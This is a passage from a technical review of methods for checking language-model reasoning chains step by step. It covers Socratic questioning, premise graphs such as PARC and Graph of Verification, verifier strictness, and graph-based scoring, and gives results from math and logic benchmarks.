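If one of five new answers to the second question is 10, matching the chain, and the other four are 14, the confidence in step 2 is 0.2. The prompt presents earlier answers as correct, so the new answers to the third question should use the wrong total of 10, match the chain's answer of 14 to that question, and give step 3 a high score. The method would then give a low score only to the step where the mistake was made, even though step 3 relies on it.

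The same answer can appear in different forms, so Shi and colleagues have a model rate from 0 to 5 how well the old answer matches the new ones. The model sees only these answers. The method then takes the step with the lowest score, finds the most common new answer to it, and has the model rewrite the whole solution using that correction. The researchers ran three rounds of this.

Their own example shows that disagreement can reveal a weak step even when every answer is wrong. Given x + y = 13 and xy = 24, the task is to find the distance from the point (x, y) to the origin. The solution factorises x² − 13x + 24 as (x − 3)(x − 8), which is wrong because the middle term would be −11x. The new attempts include (x − 4)(x − 6) and (x − 2)(x − 12), which are also wrong, since the expression has no whole-number factors. The disagreement is a good sign that the step is faulty, but a majority vote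 would only replace one mistake with another. A better solution avoids factorising, because x² + y² = 13² − 2 × 24 = 121, so the distance is 11.

The grade also depends heavily on how the model words the sub-questions. If it had reduced step 2 of the water chain to "What is 4 + 6?", every new answer would have been 10 and the step would have passed with full confidence, because the question would no longer show that a girl was missing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a solution can introduce noise, but this case is worse because the flawed chain shapes the questions meant to test it.

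*The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023) describes an earlier method that also breaks problems into sub-questions, adding more until the model rates its confidence as high. Repeated answers are a more demanding test than this rating, because a model can rate its confidence as high without doing any further work.

### What the extra questions add

Shi and colleagues compared three versions of their method with five others. In chain-of-thought, the model makes a single attempt. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its whole solution and revises it. In Debate, two copies of a model revise their answers after reading each other's. MCTSr searches through many possible revisions, and Atom of Thoughts repeatedly reduces the problem to a simpler one. The tasks were the hardest problems in MATH (a collection of competition problems), two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME),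 logic puzzles with clues about who lives where, and small Sudoku grids. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5-mini's final answers that were correct.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Zebra puzzles | Mini-Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 83.0 | 50.7 | 37.0 | 82.8 | 42.4 |
| Self-Refine | 87.0 | 63.3 | 53.7 | 82.0 | 63.6 |
| Debate | 90.6 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
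| MCTSr | 87.4 | 57.0 | 47.0 | 83.0 | 61.4 |
| Atom of Thoughts | 80.6 | 46.7 | 33.0 | 65.3 | 61.7 |
| Socratic, every round | 88.4 | 64.0 | 55.7 | 87.7 | 93.6 |
| Socratic, only if Self-Refine finds no fault | 91.6 | 68.7 | 60.3 | 87.3 | 96.1 |
| The same, with a check of the overall plan | 92.2 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 94.8 |

Questioning every step in every round beat Self-Refine by only one or two points in mathematics, but by 30 points on Sudoku. Another version, in which the model criticises the whole solution first and questions the steps only if it finds nothing wrong, beat Self-Refine by 4.6 points on MATH, 5.4 on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. The model questioned the steps only in solutions it had already given full marks, so these gains are fairly direct evidence that such questioning can reveal mistakes that an overall reading misses.

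The 6.6-point difference on AIME is less certain than it looks, because each year has only 30 problems and the difference is about two of them. Some of the gain may also come from giving the model more attempts. Shi and colleagues report that the method kept its advantage on AIME 2025 with a comparable amount of compute, so extra attempts are less likely to explain the whole gain.

With the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, Debate did better than all three Socratic versions on MATH, AIME 2025 and Sudoku, so these results do not support the paper's claim that the method consistently beats its rivals. On 915 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the full GPT-5 model got 28.0% right in a single attempt, 26.6% with Self-Refine and 29.6% with the Socratic method including the plan check, which is about 15 more questions than in a single attempt.

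A general request to check the work often helps little. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles at first, 33.0% after rechecking its answers against the clues, and 32.1% after a second recheck. In the table above, Self-Refine didn't help GPT-5-mini on similar puzzles either, while the Socratic versions gained about five points.

All of these figures measure correct answers after revision. They are only indirect evidence of how well the confidence scores identify bad steps, and they cannot be compared with SocREval's correlations with expert ratings.

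### Questioning the model that wrote the answer

A grader usually has to interpret a finished chain on its own. In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the grader could question the model that wrote the answer. The interviewer, GPT-4o, first altered questions from existing tests so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. When a model got something wrong, the interviewer pointed out the mistake without giving the solution, and the model tried again. The interviewer also asked follow-up questions, such as "How did you determine Jasmine's rate of water consumption per mile?"

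On 500 problems from MATH, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | First answer | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 8.8 | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |

Llama-3.1-70B started behind Qwen2.5-Math-7B but finished well ahead of it. The first answers alone don't show this difference in how well the models use criticism. Only wrong answers got another try, which made some improvement almost guaranteed, so the comparison between models is more informative than the gains themselves.

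Follow-up questions can also help distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding when both would produce the same written chain. Asked how much the two girls got between them, the model that wrote the water chain might answer 8 and correct the total, or it might repeat 4. Kim and colleagues found that models were generally better at follow-up questions on problems they had solved than on problems they had failed, which suggests that the follow-ups measure some of the same understanding.

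A model writes its reply to "How did you determine this?" after giving its answer, so an interview can't show whether the original chain is faithful. The interviewer also makes mistakes; its accuracy was about 90% in Kim and colleagues' checks. The method needs access to the model that wrote the chain, so it can't be used when that model is no longer available.

### Shared mistakes and the price of asking

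Re-answering works best when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of question in the same way four times out of five. A chain with that mistake will get a confidence of about 0.8, while a chain with the correct answer will get 0.2. Socratic Self-Refine would then flag the correct step as weak and tell the model to replace it with the mistake.

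Chang and Chang make a more general version of this objection. They argue that when a model questions itself, all its answers come from closely related probability distributions, so the answers may agree because of the model's tendencies rather than because they are true. They add that elenchus needs someone to hold the opposing position, which a model on its own lacks. The objection also applies to CRIT as Chang first ran it, because GPT-3 supplied both the ratings and the counter-arguments.

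Agreement between a model's answers carries some information about how far to trust them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), taking the most common of several answers made four language models more accurate in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, and the level of agreement helped to show how reliable an answer was. A second model can provide a more independent check, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

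The amount of computation is a more practical limit. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) notes that the computation needed to sample several solutions rises in proportion to their number. With Socratic Self-Refine, a ten-step chain and five new answers per step would take 62 model calls per round: 50 for the answers, 10 to compare them, one to split the chain and one to rewrite it. SocREval takes one call. For each question, the model must also read all the earlier question-and-answer pairs. Using the questions only when a simpler check finds no fault reduces the number of calls. The work in CRIT can grow even faster. If a document gives three reasons and each cites a source with three reasons of its own, there are 12 reasons to examine, and one more layer brings the total to 39. Chang's procedure sets no limit on the number of layers.

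A model that answered the same question the same way every time could still disagree with people about the quality of a reasoning chain. It would accept a true but useless remark, such as "Each girl got less than the boy", every time it was asked, even though an expert could mark the remark down.

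## Checking each step against its premises

When Socratic Self-Refine checks the tenth step of a solution, the model's input also includes the nine steps before it, although the tenth probably depends on only one or two of them. The steps it depends on, along with any facts it takes from the question, are its premises. A reasoning graph shows each step as a node, with an arrow to it from each of its premises. Arrows run only from earlier steps to later ones, so the graph has no loops and no step can support itself.

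A reasoning graph could help a grader by letting it read only what a step depends on, since language models do worse on word problems that contain irrelevant sentences. The graph also shows how far a mistake spreads, because only the steps that depend on the wrong step inherit its error.

### Making the model cite its premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of this idea in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-3.5 write its solutions in a fixed format called Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question, then numbers each step and cites the premises it uses. For the water problem, it might list the 24 litres (#1), the two girls' shares of 1/6 each (#2), the boy's 6 litres (#3) and the question to answer (#4). The first step would then be "#5 (by #1, #2): each girl got 4 litres". To check a step, they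 gave GPT-3.5 only that step and the premises it cites. A solution passes if all its steps pass.

The researchers tested this on six tasks, including GSM8K, MATH, questions about dates, and a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words. For each task they used 50 sound and 50 flawed examples, as judged by people. These are the averages over the six tasks:

| What GPT-3.5 read | Worked examples in the prompt | Sound reasoning accepted | Flawed reasoning rejected | Average |
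|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and its cited premises | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step and its cited premises | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 approved almost everything when it was given a whole chain. The effect of a shorter context is clearest in the two tests that used single steps and one worked example. Cutting the text down to the cited premises raised the average from 57% to 69%. The short context gave only 53% without the worked example, so the example mattered at least as much as the trimming.

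Trimming did not help with the last-letters puzzle, where the grader still caught only 6% of the flawed reasoning. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step builds on all the earlier ones, leaving nothing to trim.

The check also depends on each step citing the right premises. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the difference between the months, not the March rainfall, so the step failed the check. The researchers count the rejection as a success because the citation was wrong, but discarding such chains slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

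A missing citation could also hide a mistake. A model that left out one of the two girls in the water problem might also fail to cite the fact that there were two, and a grader given only the cited premises would be less likely to catch the error. Even complete citations don't help if the grader misreads the problem in the same way. In another problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has after her parents give her more. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the check did not catch it.

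### How PARC builds the graph

Natural Program works only if the model that writes the chain uses the format. PARC, short for "premise-augmented reasoning chains", finds the premises afterwards, so it can grade a chain written in ordinary prose. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, set two conditions for the premises of a step. Together they must be enough to verify it, and none may be spare. If *F* is 1 when a reader can verify step *s* from a set of premises *P*, and 0 otherwise, the conditions are:

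*F*(*s* | *P*) = 1, and *F*(*s* | *P* without *p*) = 0 for every premise *p* in *P*

To check step 3 of the water chain, 24 − 10 = 14, a reader needs only the 24 litres from the question and the total of 10 from step 2. Step 1 is not a premise of step 3, because step 3 uses it only through step 2.

In practice, a language model picks the premises, and nothing ensures that its choices meet the two conditions. The researchers tried asking for all of a step's premises at once and asking about one earlier step at a time. The second method needs many more queries, since a ten-step chain has 45 pairs of steps. It was also less accurate on GSM8K chains with wrong answers, where GPT-4o's F1 for finding premises was 78, compared with 90 for the first method. When GPT-4o saw only one pair at a time, it tended to include indirect premises, such as counting step 1 as a premise of step 3 when it supports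 step 3 only through step 2.

PARC then checks each step for three kinds of error:

- **Arithmetic.** A model reads the step alone and looks for wrong calculations.
- **Logic.** A model reads the question, the premises and the step, and decides whether the step follows. The prompt tells it to assume that the premises are correct.
- **Inherited error.** A program follows the arrows and marks any step that passed both checks but has a faulty premise.

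A step that fails the arithmetic or logic check has a native error, meaning the mistake is in the step itself. A step that passes both checks but rests on a faulty premise has an accumulation error.

The graph of the water chain runs from the question to step 1, then to step 2, then to step 3, with two more arrows from the question to steps 2 and 3. A grader that made no mistakes would label it like this:

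| Step | Premises | Arithmetic | Logic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 1/6 × 24 = 4 | Question | Passes | Passes | Correct |
| 2. 4 + 6 = 10 | Question, step 1 | Passes | Fails, because it omits one girl | Native error |
| 3. 24 − 10 = 14 | Question, step 2 | Passes | Passes, assuming the total is 10 | Accumulation error |

The arithmetic check can't find the mistake in step 2, because 4 + 6 is 10. The logic check can find it, because its prompt always includes the question, which mentions both girls.

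Labels like these cover the case that REVEAL left undefined, a correct inference from a false conclusion. They also let a good step count as correct when it comes after a bad one. Suppose the water chain went on to say that the boy got 6/24, or a quarter, of the water. This step comes after the mistake but depends only on the question, so it is still correct.

A graph could also help with mistakes that a model later corrects. If the final step uses only the corrected total, the wrong total is not among its premises. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test PARC on the long chains of reasoning models, so it is unclear how reliably a grader would identify each step's premises in them.

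Another option is to leave out doubtful premises instead of assuming they are true. ARES, a method from *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), does this by estimating the probability that each step follows from the earlier ones, and keeping the step as a premise for later steps with that probability. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Suppose step 2 of the water chain has a probability of 0.1, and step 3 has a probability of 0.95 when the total of 10 is available as a premise and 0.05 when it isn't. The score for step 3 is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, so step 3 fails along with step 2.

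On very long artificial chains, ARES reached an F1 of 90.3%, 27.6 points higher than other methods. On PRMBench it did no better than a plain prompt that had the model read the whole chain and label every step. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt scored 64.3% and ARES 64.0%. With the smaller model Qwen3-4B, the scores were 67.5% and 63.6%. Removing bad premises may help mainly when a chain is long and its dependencies are clear.

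### Testing PARC on PERL

Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL to test PARC. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. Of the 607 solutions in PERL, 203 reach the correct answer, 214 reach a wrong one, and 190 were correct until GPT-4o inserted a mistake and adjusted the later steps to match. The steps include 764 native errors and 741 accumulation errors, so a grader that overlooks inherited errors would miss about half of the faulty steps.

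The premise and error labels come from o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, so PERL scores mostly measure agreement with that model rather than with people. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 and the error labels in 5. The disagreement rate for error labels was therefore 7%, but with so few samples the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

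GPT-4o found 94% of the labelled premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. Its precision was lower, at 86% and 69%, so nearly a third of the premises it listed on MATH were unnecessary according to the labels. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall than precision, since an extra premise does little harm while a missing one can make a step impossible to check. This is reasonable, but it means the graph often fails their second condition. Model size also matters, as Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the premises on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60%.

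The average chain in PERL has about 11 premises, so at a recall of 94%, nearly half of such chains would lack at least one premise if misses were independent. These omissions seem to have little effect on grading. On GSM8K, GPT-4o labelled 78.7% of steps correctly with o1-preview's premises and 79.8% with its own. The largest gap for GPT-4o was on MetaMathQA, another of the collections, where it labelled 82.9% of steps correctly with o1-preview's premises and 79.4% with its own.

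The main experiment compares PARC with a grader that also judges one step at a time but reads everything before that step. Each step counts as correct, a native error or an accumulation error, and the score is the average percentage of steps with the right label.

| Grader | GSM8K, all earlier text | GSM8K, PARC | MATH, all earlier text | MATH, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
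| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 | 69.7 | 56.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 72.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain of 6 to 16 points, but their full results range from a loss of 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH to a gain of 17 for Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K.

Much of the improvement is in labelling accumulation errors, which steps inherit from earlier ones. On GSM8K chains with wrong answers, GPT-4o correctly labelled 45% of accumulation errors with PARC, up from 13%, and 55% of native errors, up from 48%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose from 12% to 58% for accumulation errors and from 61% to 75% for native errors. With PARC, a program finds accumulation errors by following the arrows between steps, while the baseline model had to label them itself.

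The baseline prompt probably made accumulation errors harder to detect than necessary. It instructed the model to consider only whether the current step was valid, and to mark it as correct unless it found a specific error. But an accumulation error is a valid step, so the instructions conflicted. The baseline model also had to choose among four labels at once, while PARC has separate prompts for arithmetic and logic. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the shorter context. Ling and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for that, although it used a much older model.

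Artificial errors were easier to find than natural ones, as with ROSCOE. With PARC, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K chains with inserted errors, but only 65% in chains where Llama had made its own.

A graph can also help a person trace a mistake. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reuses PARC's prompt with GPT-5 to find the premises of each step, as part of an interactive method for diagnosing faulty chains.

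### Graph of Verification

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, argue that picking out minimal premises is too unreliable in ordinary prose. Their method lets the user decide how much of a solution to check at a time and how much of the earlier text to supply. It works as follows:

1. Put the nodes in an order in which every premise comes before the steps that use it, known as a topological order.
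2. Check single nodes, or group neighbouring ones into blocks such as paragraphs.
3. With each node or block, supply either its direct premises or everything that has already passed.
4. Stop at the first failure and report it.

In one of their examples, Mario needs snowshoes for six sled dogs with four legs each, at $12 a pair. The solution counts 24 legs, concludes that he needs 24 pairs and arrives at $288. He needs only 12 pairs, which cost $144. The graph has three facts (the legs, the dogs and the price) and three conclusions. These can be arranged in ten valid orders, because the price can come anywhere before the final multiplication. A model that checked the whole solution at once marked it correct and repeated the claim that each pair covers one leg. When it checked one paragraph at a time, it flagged that claim as an error because a pair covers two legs.

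The first large test used number triangles. Each triangle starts with a row of random four-digit numbers. Adding each pair of neighbours gives the next row, and this continues until one number is left. About half of the triangles had one digit changed in one of the sums. Qwen2.5-72B had to accept the correct triangles and find the first error in the others. The scores are first-error F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on these two tasks.

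| Starting numbers | Sums to check | Whole triangle at once | One sum at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

The holistic grader's performance collapsed somewhere between 6 and 15 sums, even though it was prompted to go through the solution piece by piece. This is strong evidence that a model can become unreliable when it checks a long list in a single reply. It is much weaker evidence for graphs, because each stepwise prompt contained only one sum. The model was answering up to 28 separate addition questions, on which a calculator would have scored 100. The stepwise method would also miss a number copied wrongly from one row to the next, because the new sum could still be right. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers only changed the results of sums.

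ProcessBench is a more realistic test because its solutions are in natural language. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers give no PARC result for OlympiadBench, its subset of olympiad-level problems.

| Problems | Method | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Holistic | 98.4% | 61.4% | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | PARC | 97.8% | 59.7% | 74.1 |
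| GSM8K | Graph of Verification | 98.9% | 67.6% | 80.3 |
| MATH | Holistic | 91.9% | 45.3% | 60.7 |
| MATH | PARC | 86.7% | 53.9% | 66.5 |
| MATH | Graph of Verification | 90.3% | 64.4% | 75.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Holistic | 88.5% | 33.7% | 48.9 |
| OlympiadBench | Graph of Verification | 84.0% | 49.4% | 62.2 |

Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as a block and checked the blocks in order, giving the model all the earlier text each time. The reasoning graph is therefore a straight line, and the method is ordinary stepwise grading. The large gain over holistic grading comes from judging each paragraph in a separate call, not from knowing which steps depend on which.

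The comparison with PARC is less reliable because Fang and colleagues did not run the two methods side by side. PARC's code was not available, so they took its figures from the PARC authors' public rebuttal to reviewers. Differences in the prompts could account for part of the gap.

The result also seems to contradict the one on PERL. With GPT-4o on PERL's MATH problems, PARC scored 10 points higher than a stepwise grader that read all the earlier text. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, a grader of that kind scored about 9 points higher than PARC. The amount of context can't explain both results.

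The scoring may explain some of the difference. ProcessBench counts only the first wrong step, so PARC gets no credit for recognising inherited errors, where it gained most on PERL. Graph of Verification also stops at the first failure, so the model never has to judge a step that follows one it has already found faulty, and its prompt describes all the earlier steps as correct. The PERL baseline had to continue past the first mistake with conflicting instructions. The choice between the two methods probably depends more on what the grader is meant to find than on how much text it reads.

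Stepwise checking also costs more. With Qwen2.5-32B, the GSM8K part of ProcessBench cost $0.36 instead of $0.10, and a set of 500 number triangles cost $1.33 instead of $0.14. Larger blocks reduce the cost, but treating the whole solution as one block is the same as holistic grading.

### More errors caught, more false alarms

Some models reject many more correct solutions when they check each step. In *NCV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method that by default also checks steps in sequence, with all the verified earlier steps as context. In the form that uses the least compute, the model answers only yes or no, three times for each step, and the majority decides. The table compares both methods with the same holistic baseline on OlympiadBench. The last column is the arithmetic mean of the two percentages.

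| Model | Method | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located | F1 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Holistic | 90.0% | 30.9% | 46.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Graph of Verification | 64.6% | 57.0% | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | NCV | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Holistic | 88.5% | 33.7% | 48.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Graph of Verification | 84.0% | 49.4% | 62.2 | 66.7 |
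| Qwen2.5-72B | NCV | 74.3% | 44.8% | 55.9 | 59.6 |

F1 is lower when a grader's accuracy differs between correct and flawed solutions, so it can rise just because the two percentages move closer together. With Llama 3.3 70B, Graph of Verification raised F1 by more than 14 points, but the plain average hardly changed, because the model had become stricter without getting better at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. With NCV, F1 rose even though the average fell by almost 9 points. The gain for Qwen2.5-72B with Graph of Verification is more convincing, because the model located many more errors while rejecting only a few more correct solutions.

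False alarms add up because a correct solution has to pass every check. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct ten-step solution will pass 82% of the time and a twenty-step one only 67% of the time. In PARC, one false alarm can also cause others, because the program marks every step that depends on the rejected one as an accumulation error. This may partly explain why the share of steps that Llama 3.1 8B labelled as correct in correct MATH solutions fell from 91% to 51%.

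Strictness is partly a property of the model, and researchers can adjust it directly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, examined steps that the model Qwen3-8B had misjudged. When it missed an error, it often repeated the wrong calculation instead of redoing it. When it rejected a good step, it often treated a matter of style as a mistake. The researchers suspected that the model was already leaning towards a verdict before it wrote its assessment. They compared its internal state just before false approvals with that just before correct rejections, and added the average difference to its internal state during grading. This made the model stricter, so it caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

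To avoid this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues first estimate from the model's internal state whether the whole solution is likely to be correct, then make the model more lenient or stricter accordingly. On ProcessBench with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, this method scored 3.7 F1 points higher than a vote among several gradings and used a quarter of the computation. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's website or interface.

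*VeryTrace* (2026) describes a grader that converts each step into a structured form so that a program can do more of the checking. In a small test on GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench, the grader wrongly accepted 9.7% of the time and wrongly rejected 11.4% of the time. Steps that do not fit the available forms may still need a language model to judge them.

On very hard problems, leniency becomes the bigger risk. In tests on *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set based on recent mathematics competitions, weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct. Dividing a proof into steps can't help much if the grader doesn't understand the mathematics in any of them.

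The best balance between locating errors and accepting correct solutions depends on how many of the solutions are faulty. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B grades 1,000 olympiad solutions, 800 of them correct. At the rates in the table, the holistic grader would reject 80 correct solutions and locate the error in 62 of the 200 faulty ones. Graph of Verification would reject 283 correct solutions and locate 114 errors, so it would reject about four more correct solutions for each additional error it located. If 800 of the solutions were faulty instead, Graph of Verification would locate 209 more errors than the holistic grader and reject only 51 more correct solutions.

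## Measuring the reasoning graph as a whole

PARC uses a reasoning graph to choose what a model reads when it checks a step. Several methods from 2026 turn a chain into a graph or a string of labels and compute a single number from it, without checking each step. The number can be hard to interpret because researchers have mostly compared it with answer accuracy or tests on the model rather than human ratings.

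### How far apart several chains are

*GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) starts with several reasoning chains for the same question. In its example, a laptop has 2% battery left, the charger is within reach, and the user needs to keep working. The options are to restart the laptop, close all applications, lower the screen brightness or plug in the charger.

In the experiments, a model writes 20 reasoning chains of three to six steps and notes which earlier steps each step depends on. GPT-4o then splits the steps into short single facts. These facts become the nodes of the graph, and the stated dependencies become its arrows.

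To compare two graphs, a program pairs up their facts so that the meanings match as closely as possible. Poor matches and leftover facts or arrows add to a total cost, which the program divides by the average size of the two graphs to get *g*. If *c* is the cosine similarity of the two conclusions, then:

distance = 1 − (0.4 × *c* + 0.6 × e^(−5*g*²))

Two of the laptop chains recommend the charger, with *c* = 0.98 and *g* = 0.18, so their distance is 1 − (0.39 + 0.51) = 0.10. Suppose a third chain recommends lowering the brightness and is 0.50 away from each of them. The mean distance is (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 = 0.37. Coherence is 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, and uncertainty is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

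Now suppose all three chains lead to the recommendation to lower the brightness, because they rely on the same made-up fact, that charging a nearly empty battery damages it. If the chains are 0.10 apart, the uncertainty falls to 0.09. The calculation measures only how much a model's reasoning varies between attempts. It doesn't compare the chains with the question or with known facts, so, like Socratic Self-Refine, it misses a mistake that the model makes every time. Two different solutions to the water problem would also raise the uncertainty, even if both were correct.

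Revalor and colleagues tested how repetition affects coherence by replacing more and more of the chains with near copies of one of them. Coherence hardly rose until about 40% of the chains were copies, then climbed to about 0.9 on every set of questions. They acknowledge that the coherence score cannot distinguish sound agreement from complete repetition of one invented argument.

The distance also depends little on how the facts connect, because the program matches arrows separately from facts and gives every arrow the same weight. If it works as described, rearranging the arrows would not change the distance as long as their number and the conclusions stayed the same. The formula cannot give a coherence below 0.42, but the researchers report values as low as 0.34 for unrelated chains, so the experiments seem to have used a different calculation.

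They compared the uncertainty score with faithfulness. In the main test, which resembles Yu and colleagues' experiment, they counted a chain as faithful if the model needed all of it to reach its final answer. A good uncertainty score should be high when faithfulness is low, so the correlation should be negative. It was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question set, but usually weak. The medians for the three models were −0.19, −0.17 and −0.13, and a correlation of −0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation. The strongest result, −0.54, came from a set of only 30 competition problems. Each of two earlier uncertainty measures did worse in 14 of the 18 combinations.

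A different experiment, which involved human judgement, used the graphs to choose an answer. The program took the answer of the most central chain, roughly the one closest to all the others, instead of the most common answer. When only one of the two methods was right, a human annotator and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether its reasoning was sound. They judged it sound in 72% of the central-chain cases and 47% of the majority-vote cases, averaged over models and question sets. The comparison was not quite even, because a majority-vote answer counted as sound only if most of the chains behind it were. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the central chain gave fewer correct answers than majority voting, by 7.6 points on GSM8K and 9.0 on a set of medical exam questions.

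### Predicting the answer from the graph

Other methods need only one chain. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) cuts long chains at words such as "So" and "Wait". An entailment model, the kind of classifier ROSCOE uses to find contradictions, then predicts whether earlier text implies or contradicts each new step. A step can have up to three incoming arrows for entailment and up to two for contradiction.

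The researchers then trained a graph network, a small neural network that combines the embedding of each step's text with the embeddings of neighbouring steps in the graph. The network labels whole chains, not steps, and the researchers trained it on labels that record only whether the final answer was correct. Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer therefore counts as good in training.

The experiment used 8,000 chains from three models, half of them with correct answers. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a chain's answer was right, averaged over the two models with results for all three methods. LCoT2Tree, a 2025 method, uses a language model to help arrange the chain as a tree.

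| Method | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chain | 75.0 | 64.6 | 79.9 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| LCoT2Tree | 79.2 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
| LCoT-GV | 70.3 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 68.9 | 76.6 |

LCoT-GV beats the tree by one point. Jaulmes and Alam report an average of 74.7 for the tree, which is lower than the mean of their figures for the four tasks. On MATH, the graph network did worse than a classifier that used only the length of the chain.

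The gains are on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Jaulmes and Alam suggest that entailment models handle such text better than mathematics. Another possible reason is that the network learned which problems are hard. These two datasets have fewer than 1,000 problems each, so the 2,000 chains from each must include several for the same problem. The researchers do not mention keeping those chains together when splitting the data for training and testing. If they didn't, chains for the same problem could be in both the training and test data. This would have helped much less on MATH and MMLU-Pro, which have about 12,000 problems each.

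The graph's contribution is also unclear. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with facts about the graph's shape, such as how many arrows enter and leave each node, average accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, where guessing would get 50%. They did not test the embeddings without the graph.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and hides the text from the network. In its method, CoT2Graph, Llama 3.1 8B reads every pair of steps and classifies how the later step relates to the earlier one. The later step may draw an inference from the earlier one, use it as background, comment on it, repeat it, or plan or check the reasoning. Llama also rates the strength of each link from 0 to 10. Repeated steps merge into one node, so a chain that returns to an earlier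 result can form a loop, which PARC's graphs do not allow.

The network sees only the positions of the steps and the arrows between them. It too predicts whether the final answer is correct. These are its accuracies on GPQA:

| Model that wrote the chains | Length of the chain | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
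| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

The lead over the tree is about two points each time. For the first model, this is no larger than the typical variation between the 11 random splits of the data. A simpler network that received the same information averaged over the whole chain, without the links between steps, scored 68.4%, so the links added about two points as well.

CoT2Graph did better at choosing among five attempts at each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions. Its choices were correct 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for attempts picked at random. A process reward model reached 47.1% and an outcome reward model 50.8%, although both had access to the text. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 68.3%.

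To explain failures, Banfi and colleagues looked for the steps that most influenced the network's predictions. In chains that the network correctly accepted, these steps were mostly in the first quarter, where the model plans its approach. In chains that the network correctly rejected, they were nearer the middle and often had many incoming arrows, because the model was combining several lines of reasoning. The researchers present these as associations, not causes. A hard question could lead the model both to combine many lines of reasoning midway and to reach a wrong answer.

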